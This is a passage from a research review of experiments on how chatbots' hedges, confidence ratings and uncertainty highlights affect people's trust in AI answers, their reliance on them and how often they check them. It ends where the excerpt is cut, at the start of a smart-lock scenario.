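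This is the best evidence so far that inaccurate hedging is a fault of training and not a limit of language models, since two small models, once trained, did better than much larger commercial ones. But the trained models still got around half of the questions wrong, and the method mainly rewards them for reporting their internal confidence, which can be high on a wrong answer. Llama's internal confidence was a slightly worse guide to whether its answers were correct with the sixth step than without it, though better than before training. People overwhelmingly found the hedged texts more natural and helpful than those from an earlier method, but the researchers didn't test whether readers caught more errors.

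### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules that set a higher standard for hedging than models have met in tests. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* ranks an unhedged right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer. Apart from the place given to no answer, this is the order that Fein and colleagues expected of a sound reward model. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should be calibrated and open about its own confidence.

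By OpenAI's ranking, GPT-6.2 Astra would have done better to decline most of the questions behind its 59% rate. But the model could not have identified in advance which guesses would fail, and the ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than none, so it sets no confidence level below which a model should stop guessing. GPT-5's score of 0.61 is more direct evidence of a shortfall, because it shows that the model's wording often conveyed more or less confidence than its repeated answers implied. GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and Liu and colleagues did not test its successors.

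The resampling method measures exactly what Anthropic's rule concerns, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Liu and Cohan tested a Claude model. The rate of about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't show whether Claude follows the rule. It shows that the model often attempts questions it can't answer correctly, but the model may have been sincerely confident in those answers or may have hedged them.

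## Experiments on answers worded with doubt

Hedges may change what users do even when they match a model's errors only loosely. To test the effects of hedges, researchers have shown people answers worded with different amounts of doubt. Some recorded whether people accepted the answers, while others asked them how likely the answers were to be right or how much they trusted the system. The results depend partly on which of these the researchers measured.

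### Hedges in a medical search engine

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, ran the most detailed of these experiments. They asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions, chosen because few laypeople would know the answers and popular search engines didn't show them straight away. People could consult any source they liked. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups:

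- 104 people saw answers from "AI system A", a fictional search engine, without hedges.
- 92 people saw the same answers, but half began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like".
- 94 people saw the same answers, but half began with an impersonal hedge such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like".
- 114 people saw no AI answers.

The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. To add a hedge, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" and left the explanation and links unchanged. They picked four questions the AI answered correctly and four it answered incorrectly, and chose at random which answers to hedge. The hedges therefore did not indicate which answers were wrong, and a participant who knew this would have ignored them.

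| Group | Same answer as the AI | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| "There is uncertainty" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The figures are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between people and between questions, so the last two columns don't average exactly to the overall accuracy. The 58.4% in the bottom row is how often people gave the same answer as the AI without having seen it.

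First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI by 6.1 percentage points and raised accuracy by 8.9 points, both statistically significant changes. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but by smaller amounts that could be due to chance. The two hedging groups didn't differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results don't establish that "I'm not sure" works better than "there is uncertainty".

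An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues suggests that the gain came from fewer people accepting wrong answers. People who saw no hedges accepted 67.0% of the AI's wrong answers, while those who saw first-person hedges accepted 52.2%. Accuracy on the questions the AI got right did not fall, so the hedges did not make people too sceptical overall. But people with no AI reached the same wrong answers only 35.3% of the time, so many people who saw hedges still accepted errors they would probably have avoided on their own.

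The AI's poor record makes the hedges look better and the AI look worse than they might in ordinary use. On yes-or-no questions, an AI that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so people who can search for themselves will usually gain by relying on it less. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the AI is right on a share a of questions, people's expected accuracy is

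$$\text{accuracy} = a\,R + (1-a)\,W$$

where R is their accuracy when the AI is right and W their accuracy when it is wrong. With the figures in the table, an AI without hedges would have to be right about 75% of the time before people did better with it than without it. With first-person hedges, the threshold falls to about 58%. If the AI were right 90% of the time, people would get about 83% of questions right without hedges, 86% with first-person hedges and 77% with no AI. The calculation assumes that people would treat a better AI's answers in the same way, which may not hold once they have used it for a while.

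### Whether the unhedged answers gained trust

The experiment also tentatively supports the theory that hedging some answers raises trust in the rest. People in the group with impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers, compared with 80.9% in the group that never saw a hedge. This resembles the effect Pennycook and colleagues found with headlines, where a missing warning made a story seem more credible.

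| Answers | Accepted overall | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with no hedges | 80.9% | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| "I'm not sure" group: unhedged answers | 79.5% | 92.9% | 56.4% |
| "I'm not sure" group: hedged answers | 73.4% | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| "There is uncertainty" group: unhedged answers | 84.7% | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| "There is uncertainty" group: hedged answers | 70.9% | 83.1% | 52.0% |

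The evidence for the theory is weak. Kim and colleagues had planned to compare whole groups, and hedged with unhedged answers within each group, but not one group's unhedged answers with another group's answers. The two percentages come from separate statistical models, and the higher one is based on four answers from each of 94 people. The effect didn't appear in the first-person group, whose members agreed with 79.5% of the unhedged answers, a slightly lower share than among people who saw no hedges.

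The breakdown by right and wrong answers is further evidence against overreliance. People in the impersonal group accepted unhedged wrong answers about as often as people who saw no hedges (67.2% and 67.0%). They agreed more often only with right answers. People in the first-person group accepted only 56.4% of the unhedged wrong answers. If this difference is real, the first-person hedges made people more careful with unhedged answers too.

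That would also explain why, within the first-person group, people got 75.7% of questions right when the answer carried a hedge and 73.6% when it didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Both figures are well above the 63.9% in the group that saw no hedges, so the improvement seems to have spread across all the answers, and a comparison within the first-person group alone would miss it.

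At least one participant reasoned as the theory predicts. This person, in the first-person group, reported opening the links when the AI lacked confidence, and said of its confident answers, "I assumed he was correct most of the time." A longer experiment might find more people who come to take plain wording as a sign that an answer is correct, since participants in this one saw only eight answers and didn't learn which were right.

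### What people thought of the hedging system

First-person hedges made people less willing to use the system. On a scale from 1 to 5, desire to use it averaged 2.91 among people who saw these hedges, compared with 3.25 among those who saw no hedges and 3.36 among those who saw impersonal ones. One participant called the AI "very non-committal" and felt unable to trust it. Yet the three groups gave the system similar ratings for ability, good intentions, honesty and how human it seemed.

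These ratings give little support to the idea that people see a chatbot as more careful when it hedges. One of the 16 questionnaire items fits the idea, since people who saw impersonal hedges rated the system's truthfulness at 3.85, compared with 3.45 among people who saw none. With so many items, one difference of this size may be due to chance.

Of the 186 people who saw the hedges, 102 understood them as the researchers had hoped, as a sign that the AI couldn't answer a particular question, for instance because it had found conflicting sources. A few suspected the AI of avoiding liability, protecting its credibility or trying to "appear thoughtful". In the first-person group, 20.7% blamed the hedges on the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group. This may be why the first-person group also caught more errors in the AI's unhedged answers.

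Hedges also changed what people said they based their answers on. In the first-person group, people reported using the AI's answer in 73.2% of cases without a hedge and 57.4% with one, and the share who reported searching the internet rose from 23.0% to 34.1%. Having an AI at all had a much larger effect on searching. People reported searching in 92.9% of cases without an AI and 19.1% with unhedged AI answers.

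All these figures warrant caution. Following rules they had set in advance, Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of the 656 people who completed the study, mostly for failing checks for attention and honest effort. The questions were also not about participants' own health, and the yes-or-no format didn't let participants accept part of an answer and reject the rest.

### How hedges and long explanations change belief

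Steyvers, Smyth and colleagues showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation. They asked how likely each answer was to be right, rather than whether people would accept it. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low internal confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

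The models' ordinary explanations did little to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, people rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer between 75% and 78% of the time. People also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions.

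The researchers measured this second problem with the expected calibration error. They sorted people's estimates into bands and compared the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\big|$$

N is the total number of estimates, |B_m| is the number in band m, conf is the average estimate in that band, and acc is the share of answers in it that are right. Suppose people give 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 60% of them are right. They give another 40 answers a 50% chance, and 50% of those are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18, and all of it comes from the answers rated at 90%.

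In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each explanation, combining three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure") with three lengths. The longest versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had 9 words and gave no reasons. Each participant saw a mix of versions.

People believed an answer less at each step down in stated confidence, whichever model had written it. They also believed answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and bare answers least. The extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, where 0.5 is chance.

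Length could therefore undo part of a hedge's effect. If a chatbot writes "I'm not sure, but the Model A should arrive in time" and adds four sentences about couriers and warehouses, a buyer may be more confident of the delivery date than the opening words justify. The long explanations also differed in content as well as hedging, because the models often gave reasons for the doubt they had been told to express. In one example, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts that stick together after a collision have the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it suggested that they might be moving in different directions. Arguments like this may explain some of the fall in belief.

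The participants saw the different levels of doubt regardless of whether the model was actually confident. UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, reported that the uncertain wording was linked to the models' internal confidence, but the researchers made that link afterwards, in a simulation. They chose two cut-off points and kept only the ratings of answers whose wording fitted the model's confidence:

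$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases}\text{"not sure"} & p \le \theta_1\\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2\\ \text{"sure"} & p > \theta_2\end{cases}$$

Here p is the model's internal confidence, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the cut-offs. In the ratings that remained, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. This is good evidence that well-placed hedges would help people judge answers. But nobody in the study used a chatbot that hedged this way throughout, so the simulation can't show how people would come to treat its unhedged answers.

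Better judgment also doesn't guarantee better decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answers after seeing the model's, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right in 39% of those cases. They were relying on their own knowledge, and most of them didn't know these subjects. In the medical experiment, by contrast, people who doubted an answer could look for a better one.

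### When people see only the opening words

Wording has its largest effect when people have nothing else to judge by. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed people difficult geography questions and only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's…". People then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Each bilingual participant saw 30 questions in English and 30 in French, German or Japanese, with 45 participants for each of these three languages.

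In an earlier test of English opening phrases, Zhou and colleagues had found that reliance ranged from almost never to almost always:

| Opening words | How often people relied on the reply |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

The figures move in steps of four points, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. The range is still far wider than in the medical experiment, where a hedge lowered agreement by 6 to 14 points. In that experiment, a full explanation with links followed the hedge and could have persuaded people that the answer was right anyway.

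Rathi and colleagues found that people also relied less on hedged replies than on emphatic ones, but relied most on plain replies such as "The answer is…". Removing words like "definitely" from a chatbot's answers would therefore not make users more cautious.

Hedges had less effect on bilingual participants in Japanese than in English. Participants relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones whenever the reply expressed confidence or doubt, and especially when it was hedged. This is probably because hedges are more common in Japanese, so a listener learns less about a speaker's confidence from each one. GPT-4o also hedged often in Japanese. When Rathi and colleagues prompted it to express its confidence, 59% of its expressions in Japanese conveyed weak confidence. More frequent hedging may therefore give Japanese users no extra protection against overtrust.

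This result is hard to reconcile with the survey by Terranova and colleagues, in which Japanese speakers heard less confidence in the most confident phrases than speakers of other languages did. But the two studies had different participants, who judged how sure an AI sounded in one and whether to rely on it in the other. A user can think a reply sounds only moderately sure and still decide not to look it up.

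Rathi and colleagues also estimated how often people would accept a wrong answer that the AI had stated emphatically:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{rely} \mid \text{emphatic}) \times P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{emphatic})$$

In English, people relied on 66.3% of emphatic replies, and 11.3% of GPT-4o's emphatic answers were wrong. Multiplying these rates gives a 7.5% risk that an emphatic answer is both wrong and relied on. In Japanese, the rates are 78.9% and 14.9%, and the risk is 11.7%. These are rough estimates, because the reliance rates come from geography questions and the error rates from academic ones. They also leave out hedged answers, so they can't be used to calculate how many errors the hedges would prevent.

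### Two studies in which doubt did not lower trust

Moderate doubt may raise trust. In *Confronting verbalized uncertainty*, Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play Codenames, a game of finding words that match a clue, with help from a language model that expressed low, medium or high uncertainty. Trust, satisfaction and performance in the game were highest when the model expressed medium uncertainty, whether or not it was accurate.

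This is the strongest sign among these experiments that doubt could contribute to overtrust. If medium doubt earns more trust even for an inaccurate model, some of that trust comes from the wording rather than the quality of the help. However, the players who saw medium doubt also performed best, so their extra trust may have been useful. To tell whether it was, one would need to know how often players followed the model's bad suggestions at each level of doubt. The comparison with low uncertainty also doesn't show how medium doubt compares with plain wording. In the reliance experiments, people relied more on plain replies than on even emphatic ones.

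In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt found no significant effect of doubt on trust among 606 Dutch adults. Participants watched a video of just under two minutes in which a first responder asked a chatbot about an emergency in a building. Before the video, one-third of the groups received no information about the chatbot's reliability. Another third learned that it was about 75% correct. The rest learned this too, and saw the chatbot's more certain statements in dark blue and its less certain ones in light blue. Afterwards, participants answered 11 questions about their trust in the chatbot and said how likely they would be to send a team into the building, wait for help or do nothing.

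Average trust ranged from 4.71 to 4.97 on a scale from 1 to 7 across the six groups, which also differed in how humanlike the chatbot's language was. If anything, information about reliability lowered trust. People told only that the chatbot was about 75% correct trusted it roughly a quarter of a point less than people told nothing about its reliability. Kellij and Kerstholt reported a p-value of 0.072 for the overall effect of reliability information on trust, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the test statistic they gave, 3.14, would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.04. This discrepancy makes the finding of no effect less certain, although any effect was small.

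The study was also a weak test of hedging. The chatbot never said "I'm not sure", and only 51% of the people who had received the 75% reliability figure alone later recalled any information about reliability. The figure probably gave them little reason to trust the chatbot less, since people who had received no information guessed on average that it was about 69% reliable.

### Why the results differ

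The results conflict less once trust and reliance are considered separately.

| Experiment | Form of doubt | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Hedges on half of the answers | Agreement and ratings of the system | Lower agreement; little change in ratings of trustworthiness |
| Steyvers and colleagues | "Not sure" to "sure" | Estimated chance that an answer is right | Lower with more doubt |
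| Rathi and colleagues | Opening phrases in four languages | Choice to rely or look up | Lower after hedges, but with more reliance on hedges in Japanese |
| Xu and colleagues | Low, medium or high doubt | Trust, satisfaction and performance | Best with medium doubt |
| Kellij and Kerstholt | A 75% reliability figure, with or without colours | Trust in the chatbot | No significant effect |

In the medical experiment, people in the impersonal group agreed with hedged answers 13.8 points less often than with unhedged ones, but they wanted to use the system no less than people who saw no hedges. If Kim and colleagues had used only a questionnaire, they might have concluded that impersonal hedges had no effect.

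The task matters because people need a way to act on their doubt. In the medical and geography experiments, they could look up the answer. The Codenames players had no fact to look up, so if they ignored the model they had to rely on their own guesses. The Dutch participants only imagined how they would act and never had to decide whether to accept a particular statement.

Wording also matters, though more doubt may not always lower trust. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, belief and reliance fell steadily as doubt increased, but trust in the word game was highest at a moderate level of doubt. Players may dislike both a partner who never admits doubt and one who always does. How doubt is shown can also change its effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual words increased agreement with an AI.

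The effect of stakes is largely unknown. The emergency in the Dutch study sounded serious, but nobody's safety depended on the participants' choices. The medical questions were not about anyone in particular, and Kim and colleagues paid everyone who finished, regardless of how many answers they got wrong. People worried about their own symptoms might take a hedge more seriously, or might be so eager for an answer that they ignore the hedge.

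### Do explicit hedges raise or lower reliance?

People rely less on answers that contain explicit hedges. In experiments, they are more likely to look up a hedged answer instead of accepting it, and they judge it less likely to be right. The effect is large when people see only a few opening words and modest when a full explanation follows. It may be weaker in languages where hedging is customary.

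The evidence on overreliance is narrower. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges reduced overall agreement with the AI. People accepted fewer of its wrong answers, but still accepted about half of them. None of these experiments shows that hedging some answers leads people to accept more errors in the unhedged ones. Most couldn't have detected this effect, because they lasted a single session and gave people little chance to learn when the AI's hedges were justified.

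## Experiments on where doubt is shown and whether people check

A hedge at the start of an answer covers everything that follows. A buyer told "I'm not sure, but the Model A has a keypad and should arrive in time" can't tell whether to check the keypad or the delivery date. Marking only the date as doubtful could make checking quicker, but it could also make the rest of the answer look reliable. People reading long answers in *U-Lens* (2026) located doubt in single words, sentences and whole passages, so it isn't obvious how much text a chatbot should mark at once.

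### Hedges on moves that people cannot see

Poelitz and colleagues studied a puzzle that a person and an AI solve together. The person, called the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces. The AI, called the Worker, sees 24 similar pieces and places pieces as the Helper instructs. The Helper can't see the board, so they have to judge from the Worker's messages whether it chose the right piece. If the Helper asks for the pink spiral and there are two, the Worker should ask which one.

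The models rarely asked for clarification. When they were given pictures of the pieces, GPT-5 asked on 16.7% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-4.1 on 3.5%. GPT-5 asked twice as often on turns where the original Worker had chosen the wrong piece (22.3%) as on turns where the Worker had chosen the right one (11.1%). With written descriptions of the pieces, there was no clear difference between these two kinds of turn.

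The researchers also had the models give a probability for each piece, and summarized the spread as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when a model assigns all its probability to one piece, and 1.39 when it divides it equally among four. Entropy rose as instructions became vaguer. It hardly changed when the researchers added lookalike pieces, even though the models made many more errors. When the models chose a lookalike, they often gave it almost as much probability as they gave the right piece when they chose correctly.

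For the experiment with people, 210 adults in the United Kingdom read recorded games and judged the Worker's moves. They estimated the chance that each move was right and chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each person saw one of five versions:

- **Default:** the Worker's original message, which often just repeated the instruction.
- **Description:** the same message with a precise description of the piece.
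- **Accurate hedges:** the description, with a hedge on about half of the wrong moves and on none of the right ones. The researchers used the correct answers to place these hedges, which a chatbot could not do.
- **Self-placed hedges:** the description, with a hedge wherever GPT-4.1's entropy exceeded 1.34.
- **Visible board:** the original message and a view of the board.

| Version | Average estimate that a move was right | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted | "AI understood Helper" (1–5) |
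|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 78% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 4.08 |
| Description | 67% | 57.1% | 78.6% | 3.60 |
| Accurate hedges | 56% | 36.4% | 73.7% | 3.24 |
| Self-placed hedges | 62% | 50.2% | 60.1% | 3.24 |
| Visible board | 54% | 30.1% | 64.8% | 3.30 |

Only about 36% of the moves were right, so all five groups overtrusted the Worker. The default group overtrusted it most and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. That group also rated the AI highest for understanding the Helper, so a smooth exchange made the AI seem to understand more than its moves justified.

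Accepted errors fell from 78% to 36%, and the description accounts for about half of that fall. It lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21.2 percentage points and left acceptance of right moves almost unchanged, although it didn't make the Worker sound less confident. People could compare the description with the instruction, so a Helper who asked for a clockwise spiral could see the mistake when the Worker described an anticlockwise one.

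Adding accurate hedges lowered acceptance of wrong moves by another 20.7 points, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). People also asked for an explanation or gave a clearer instruction on 29% of moves, compared with 19% when they saw the description alone. No group saw hedges without descriptions, so the experiment can't show how well hedges work alone.

Self-placed hedges were much less useful because GPT-4.1's probabilities separated right from wrong moves no better than chance in this set. About 69% of the hedges were on wrong moves, but 64% of all moves were wrong. Acceptance of right moves dropped from 87% to 49% when they were hedged. That comparison is only descriptive, and the smaller drop across all right moves was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

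Misplaced hedges would do more damage with a better Worker. Suppose a decision is good when a person accepts a right move or holds back on a wrong one. If the Worker is right on a share a of moves, and people accept a share R of right moves and W of wrong ones, then

$$\text{good decisions} = a\,R + (1-a)(1-W)$$

At the Worker's accuracy in the experiment, people made good decisions on about 42% of moves with the default message and 54% with self-placed hedges. If the Worker were right 80% of the time and people reacted the same way, the figures would be 68% and 58%, so people would decide better without these hedges. However, people might react differently to a more reliable partner, and the participants were judging recordings that their choices could not change.

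### Doubt about the whole answer, each step or each word

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang recorded what people did to check answers, not just what they said they would do. The 192 participants, all in the United States, answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong on four of them. They could open links in the answer or use a search box beside it. Four groups of 48 saw the same text, but three saw different displays of uncertainty and one saw none. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw none.

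| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | None | Percentage and bar | Diagram of linked claims, with percentages | Red shading |
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Clicked a link | 55.7% | No clear change | 31.8%* | No clear change |
| Searched the web | 34.2% | No clear change | 24.7%* | No clear change |
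| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Shading individual words raised the odds of agreeing with the AI by a factor of 1.62. Agreement rose by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so the shading did not help people spot errors. This suggests more overreliance, although the researchers did not test the increase on wrong answers separately. Some participants found that the shading guided their attention, while others called it "visual noise".

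The best evidence that a display of doubt can replace outside checking comes from the diagram of reasoning steps. People who saw it had lower odds of clicking a link (odds ratio 0.42) and of searching the web (0.81), where 1 would mean no difference. The ratio calculated from the percentages for searches is about 0.63, which is a larger effect than the one reported. People in this group also more often reported basing their answers on the AI, in 74.3% of cases compared with 67.5%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people treated the diagram as a form of verification.

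Yet people who saw the diagram accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw no uncertainty display, so this result shows a change in checking, not an increase in overreliance. People who saw the diagram also searched more often when the answer was wrong (33.9%) than when it was right (15.7%). Their rate for wrong answers was close to the overall rate without a display, which suggests that they mostly cut back on searches for right answers. Link clicks are harder to interpret because the paper's separate rates for right and wrong answers are inconsistent with its overall rate.

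The percentage for the whole answer was a fairly good guide to whether it was right, but people made little use of it. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 42%, 55%, 75% and 87%, while three of the right ones had 7%, 21% and 52%. People who saw these scores answered no more questions correctly. One said they had to "really dig" when the score was around 50%, and others didn't understand where the numbers came from. Some may even have read "Uncertainty: 87%" as a sign of confidence, though the researchers did not test this.

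The displays differed in more than their level of detail. The uncertainty shown for the whole answer and for each step came from the model's own estimates, while the shading came from the probability of each word. Only the diagram included arguments for and against the answer. People may have searched less because they had read these arguments, regardless of the percentages beside them. The experiment therefore compares three complete displays. Testing the effect of detail alone would require the same format and source of uncertainty at every level.

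### What a confidence rating means to users

People may check less because they take a high confidence rating as proof that the AI has already checked. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about possible designs for such ratings. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified" and saw no need to check again. Others thought a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely it followed its source. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

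Someone who reads "85% confident" as a 15% chance of error has a reason to look up a delivery date, but someone who reads it as "already verified" does not. Another interviewee used the rating as intended, to decide how much research to do.

In a survey of 1,000 regular AI users in the United States, about 95% said they checked answers at least some of the time. The most common check was looking for more information online, and one of the least common was asking the chatbot how confident it was. These habits are self-reported, and respondents neither clearly agreed nor disagreed that they assume answers are accurate until proven otherwise.

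Warren and colleagues then showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer was about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. Some screenshots had no indicator. Others had a confidence label, a confidence bubble, a percentage, source icons, or source icons with wording that expressed more or less confidence. After people rated the answer, the researchers told them whether it was correct.

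Before this, people rated answers with a high-confidence indicator as only slightly more accurate (3.77 on a scale from 1 to 5) than answers with a low-confidence one (3.62). They rated wrong answers 3.63 and right ones 3.78. People clearly overtrusted the wrong answers, but the indicators were probably not the cause, because ratings with an indicator often did not differ from ratings without one.

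Once people knew whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer had a detectable effect on trust. However, each type of confidence indicator included both high and low ratings, so this comparison can't show that the level of confidence stopped mattering. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. In a separate analysis, trust fell further on average after high-confidence answers (0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41). Warren and colleagues report especially sharp drops when a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong. This matches the research on witnesses, who lost more credibility from errors they had made confidently. Trust may also have fallen further after high-confidence answers because people thought better of those answers to begin with.

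Chatbot users often never learn whether an answer was right, so the small first impressions could last longer outside the experiment. Li and Steyvers found in *Learning to Trust* (2026) that users who get repeated feedback can learn how reliable a system's confidence is. Each person in the screenshot experiment saw only one answer and had nothing to check or decide, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance.

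General disclaimers can also make a system look careful. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), some participants took disclaimers on AI content as signs of honesty or self-awareness. One said a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information. This supports the idea that admitting doubt can earn trust, but the evidence is only some participants' comments, and a general disclaimer doesn't identify which answers are doubtful.

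### Marks that prompt people to check

Marking uncertain information can also lead people to check more. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), a search tool gave an implausibly small cargo space for a large SUV. People rarely questioned the figure when it was unmarked, but were more likely to ask a follow-up question when it was coloured to show uncertainty. The colour marked a single number that was easy to check.

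In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) found that accurate marks improved people's answers too. Twelve people answered questions about fictional company documents using AI summaries that sometimes contained errors, and they could open the documents to check. GPT-5 labelled each summary sentence as supported, contradicted or not covered by the documents, and its labels were right 96.5% of the time.

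Accuracy was 78.1% without highlights, 84.4% with suspect sentences highlighted in one colour and 87.5% with separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences. Adding explanations of the labels did not raise accuracy further (86.9%), yet people tended to rank that version as the most useful. Usefulness rankings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether people catch more errors. Accuracy was lower in a separate test in which the researchers reversed the labels.

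The source of the marks also matters. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers worked with AI code suggestions. Highlighting the words the model had given the lowest probability brought no benefit. Highlighting the parts most likely to need editing led to more edits there, and the programmers found these highlights more useful. A word can have a low probability simply because another wording would have worked equally well, even when the facts are not in doubt. The red shading in the medical experiment used the same kind of signal, which may help explain why it failed to direct people to errors.

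Warren and colleagues summarize an experiment from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) in which highlighting uncertain parts of answers reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. The self-placed hedges in the puzzle had a similar drawback and did not clearly reduce the number of errors people accepted.

### Do unmarked answers gain trust?

If people read a missing hedge as approval, they should accept an unhedged move more often when other moves are hedged. The puzzle experiment can test this because different groups judged the same moves.

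| Moves without a hedge | Accepted when no moves had hedges | Accepted when other moves had hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate hedges: wrong moves | 51% | 37% |
| Accurate hedges: right moves | 79% | 74% |
| Self-placed hedges: wrong moves | 56% | 62% |
| Self-placed hedges: right moves | 69% | 72% |

The results don't consistently support the prediction. Acceptance rose slightly in the group with self-placed hedges and fell in the group with accurate ones. Poelitz and colleagues report that the fall from 79% to 74% was not statistically significant, and they give no separate test results for the other three differences.

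Accurate hedges should have raised trust in the unhedged moves. Of every 100 moves, 64 were wrong, and about 32 of those carried a hedge. Of the 68 unhedged moves, 36 (53%) were right, compared with 36% of all moves. People therefore had good reason to accept unhedged moves more readily, but if anything they became warier of them. They also thought the Worker sounded less confident in its unhedged messages. First-person hedges seemed to have the same general effect in the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues.

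With self-placed hedges, a missing hedge was almost no evidence that a move was right, so any extra trust in the unhedged moves was a mistake. The rise from 56% to 62% for wrong moves matches the overtrust the theory predicts, but it is small enough to be due to chance.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that people read meaning into a system's silence. In the study, 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, with help from a system that estimated the likelihood of three possible causes. For one group, the researchers hid the wrong predictions and a few right ones, and showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

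For conditions the system tended to get wrong, clinicians working alone made the right treatment decision 62% of the time, compared with 50% for those who saw its predictions. Hiding the predictions recovered only part of the lost accuracy. It also led clinicians to withhold needed treatment more often than when they worked alone, as if a hidden prediction meant that the condition was probably absent. They did this even though they had confirmed beforehand that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The system was not a chatbot, and a hidden prediction differs from an unhedged answer, but the study shows that explaining what a missing signal means may not stop people from misreading it.

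*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of separate parts of an answer, warns that users may assume someone has checked the unhighlighted text. A participant in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a tool that highlights faulty arguments on web pages, raised the same concern. Neither paper measured how often this happens. The risk is greatest for errors that a model makes consistently, because methods based on repeated answers would not mark them.

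## Experiments on chatbots that ask clarifying questions

Clarifying questions can improve a chatbot's answer, but they may also make people read it less carefully. In the most direct test of whether clarifying questions lead to overreliance, Zheng and colleagues planted mistakes in a chatbot's advice on everyday decisions.

### Two questions or none

The 180 participants, whose first language was English, each worked through three of six scenarios. The six scenarios were buying earbuds, installing a smart lock, planning a night in New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Each scenario contained three smaller decisions, and each decision combined a fixed requirement with a preference that the instructions left open.

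The chatbot answered half the participants straight away and first asked the other half about the matter of taste in two of the three decisions. Everyone then read an answer of about 200 words, with one paragraph for each decision. Of the three answers each person saw, one met every requirement and the other two each broke one requirement.

The smart lock scenario went like this:

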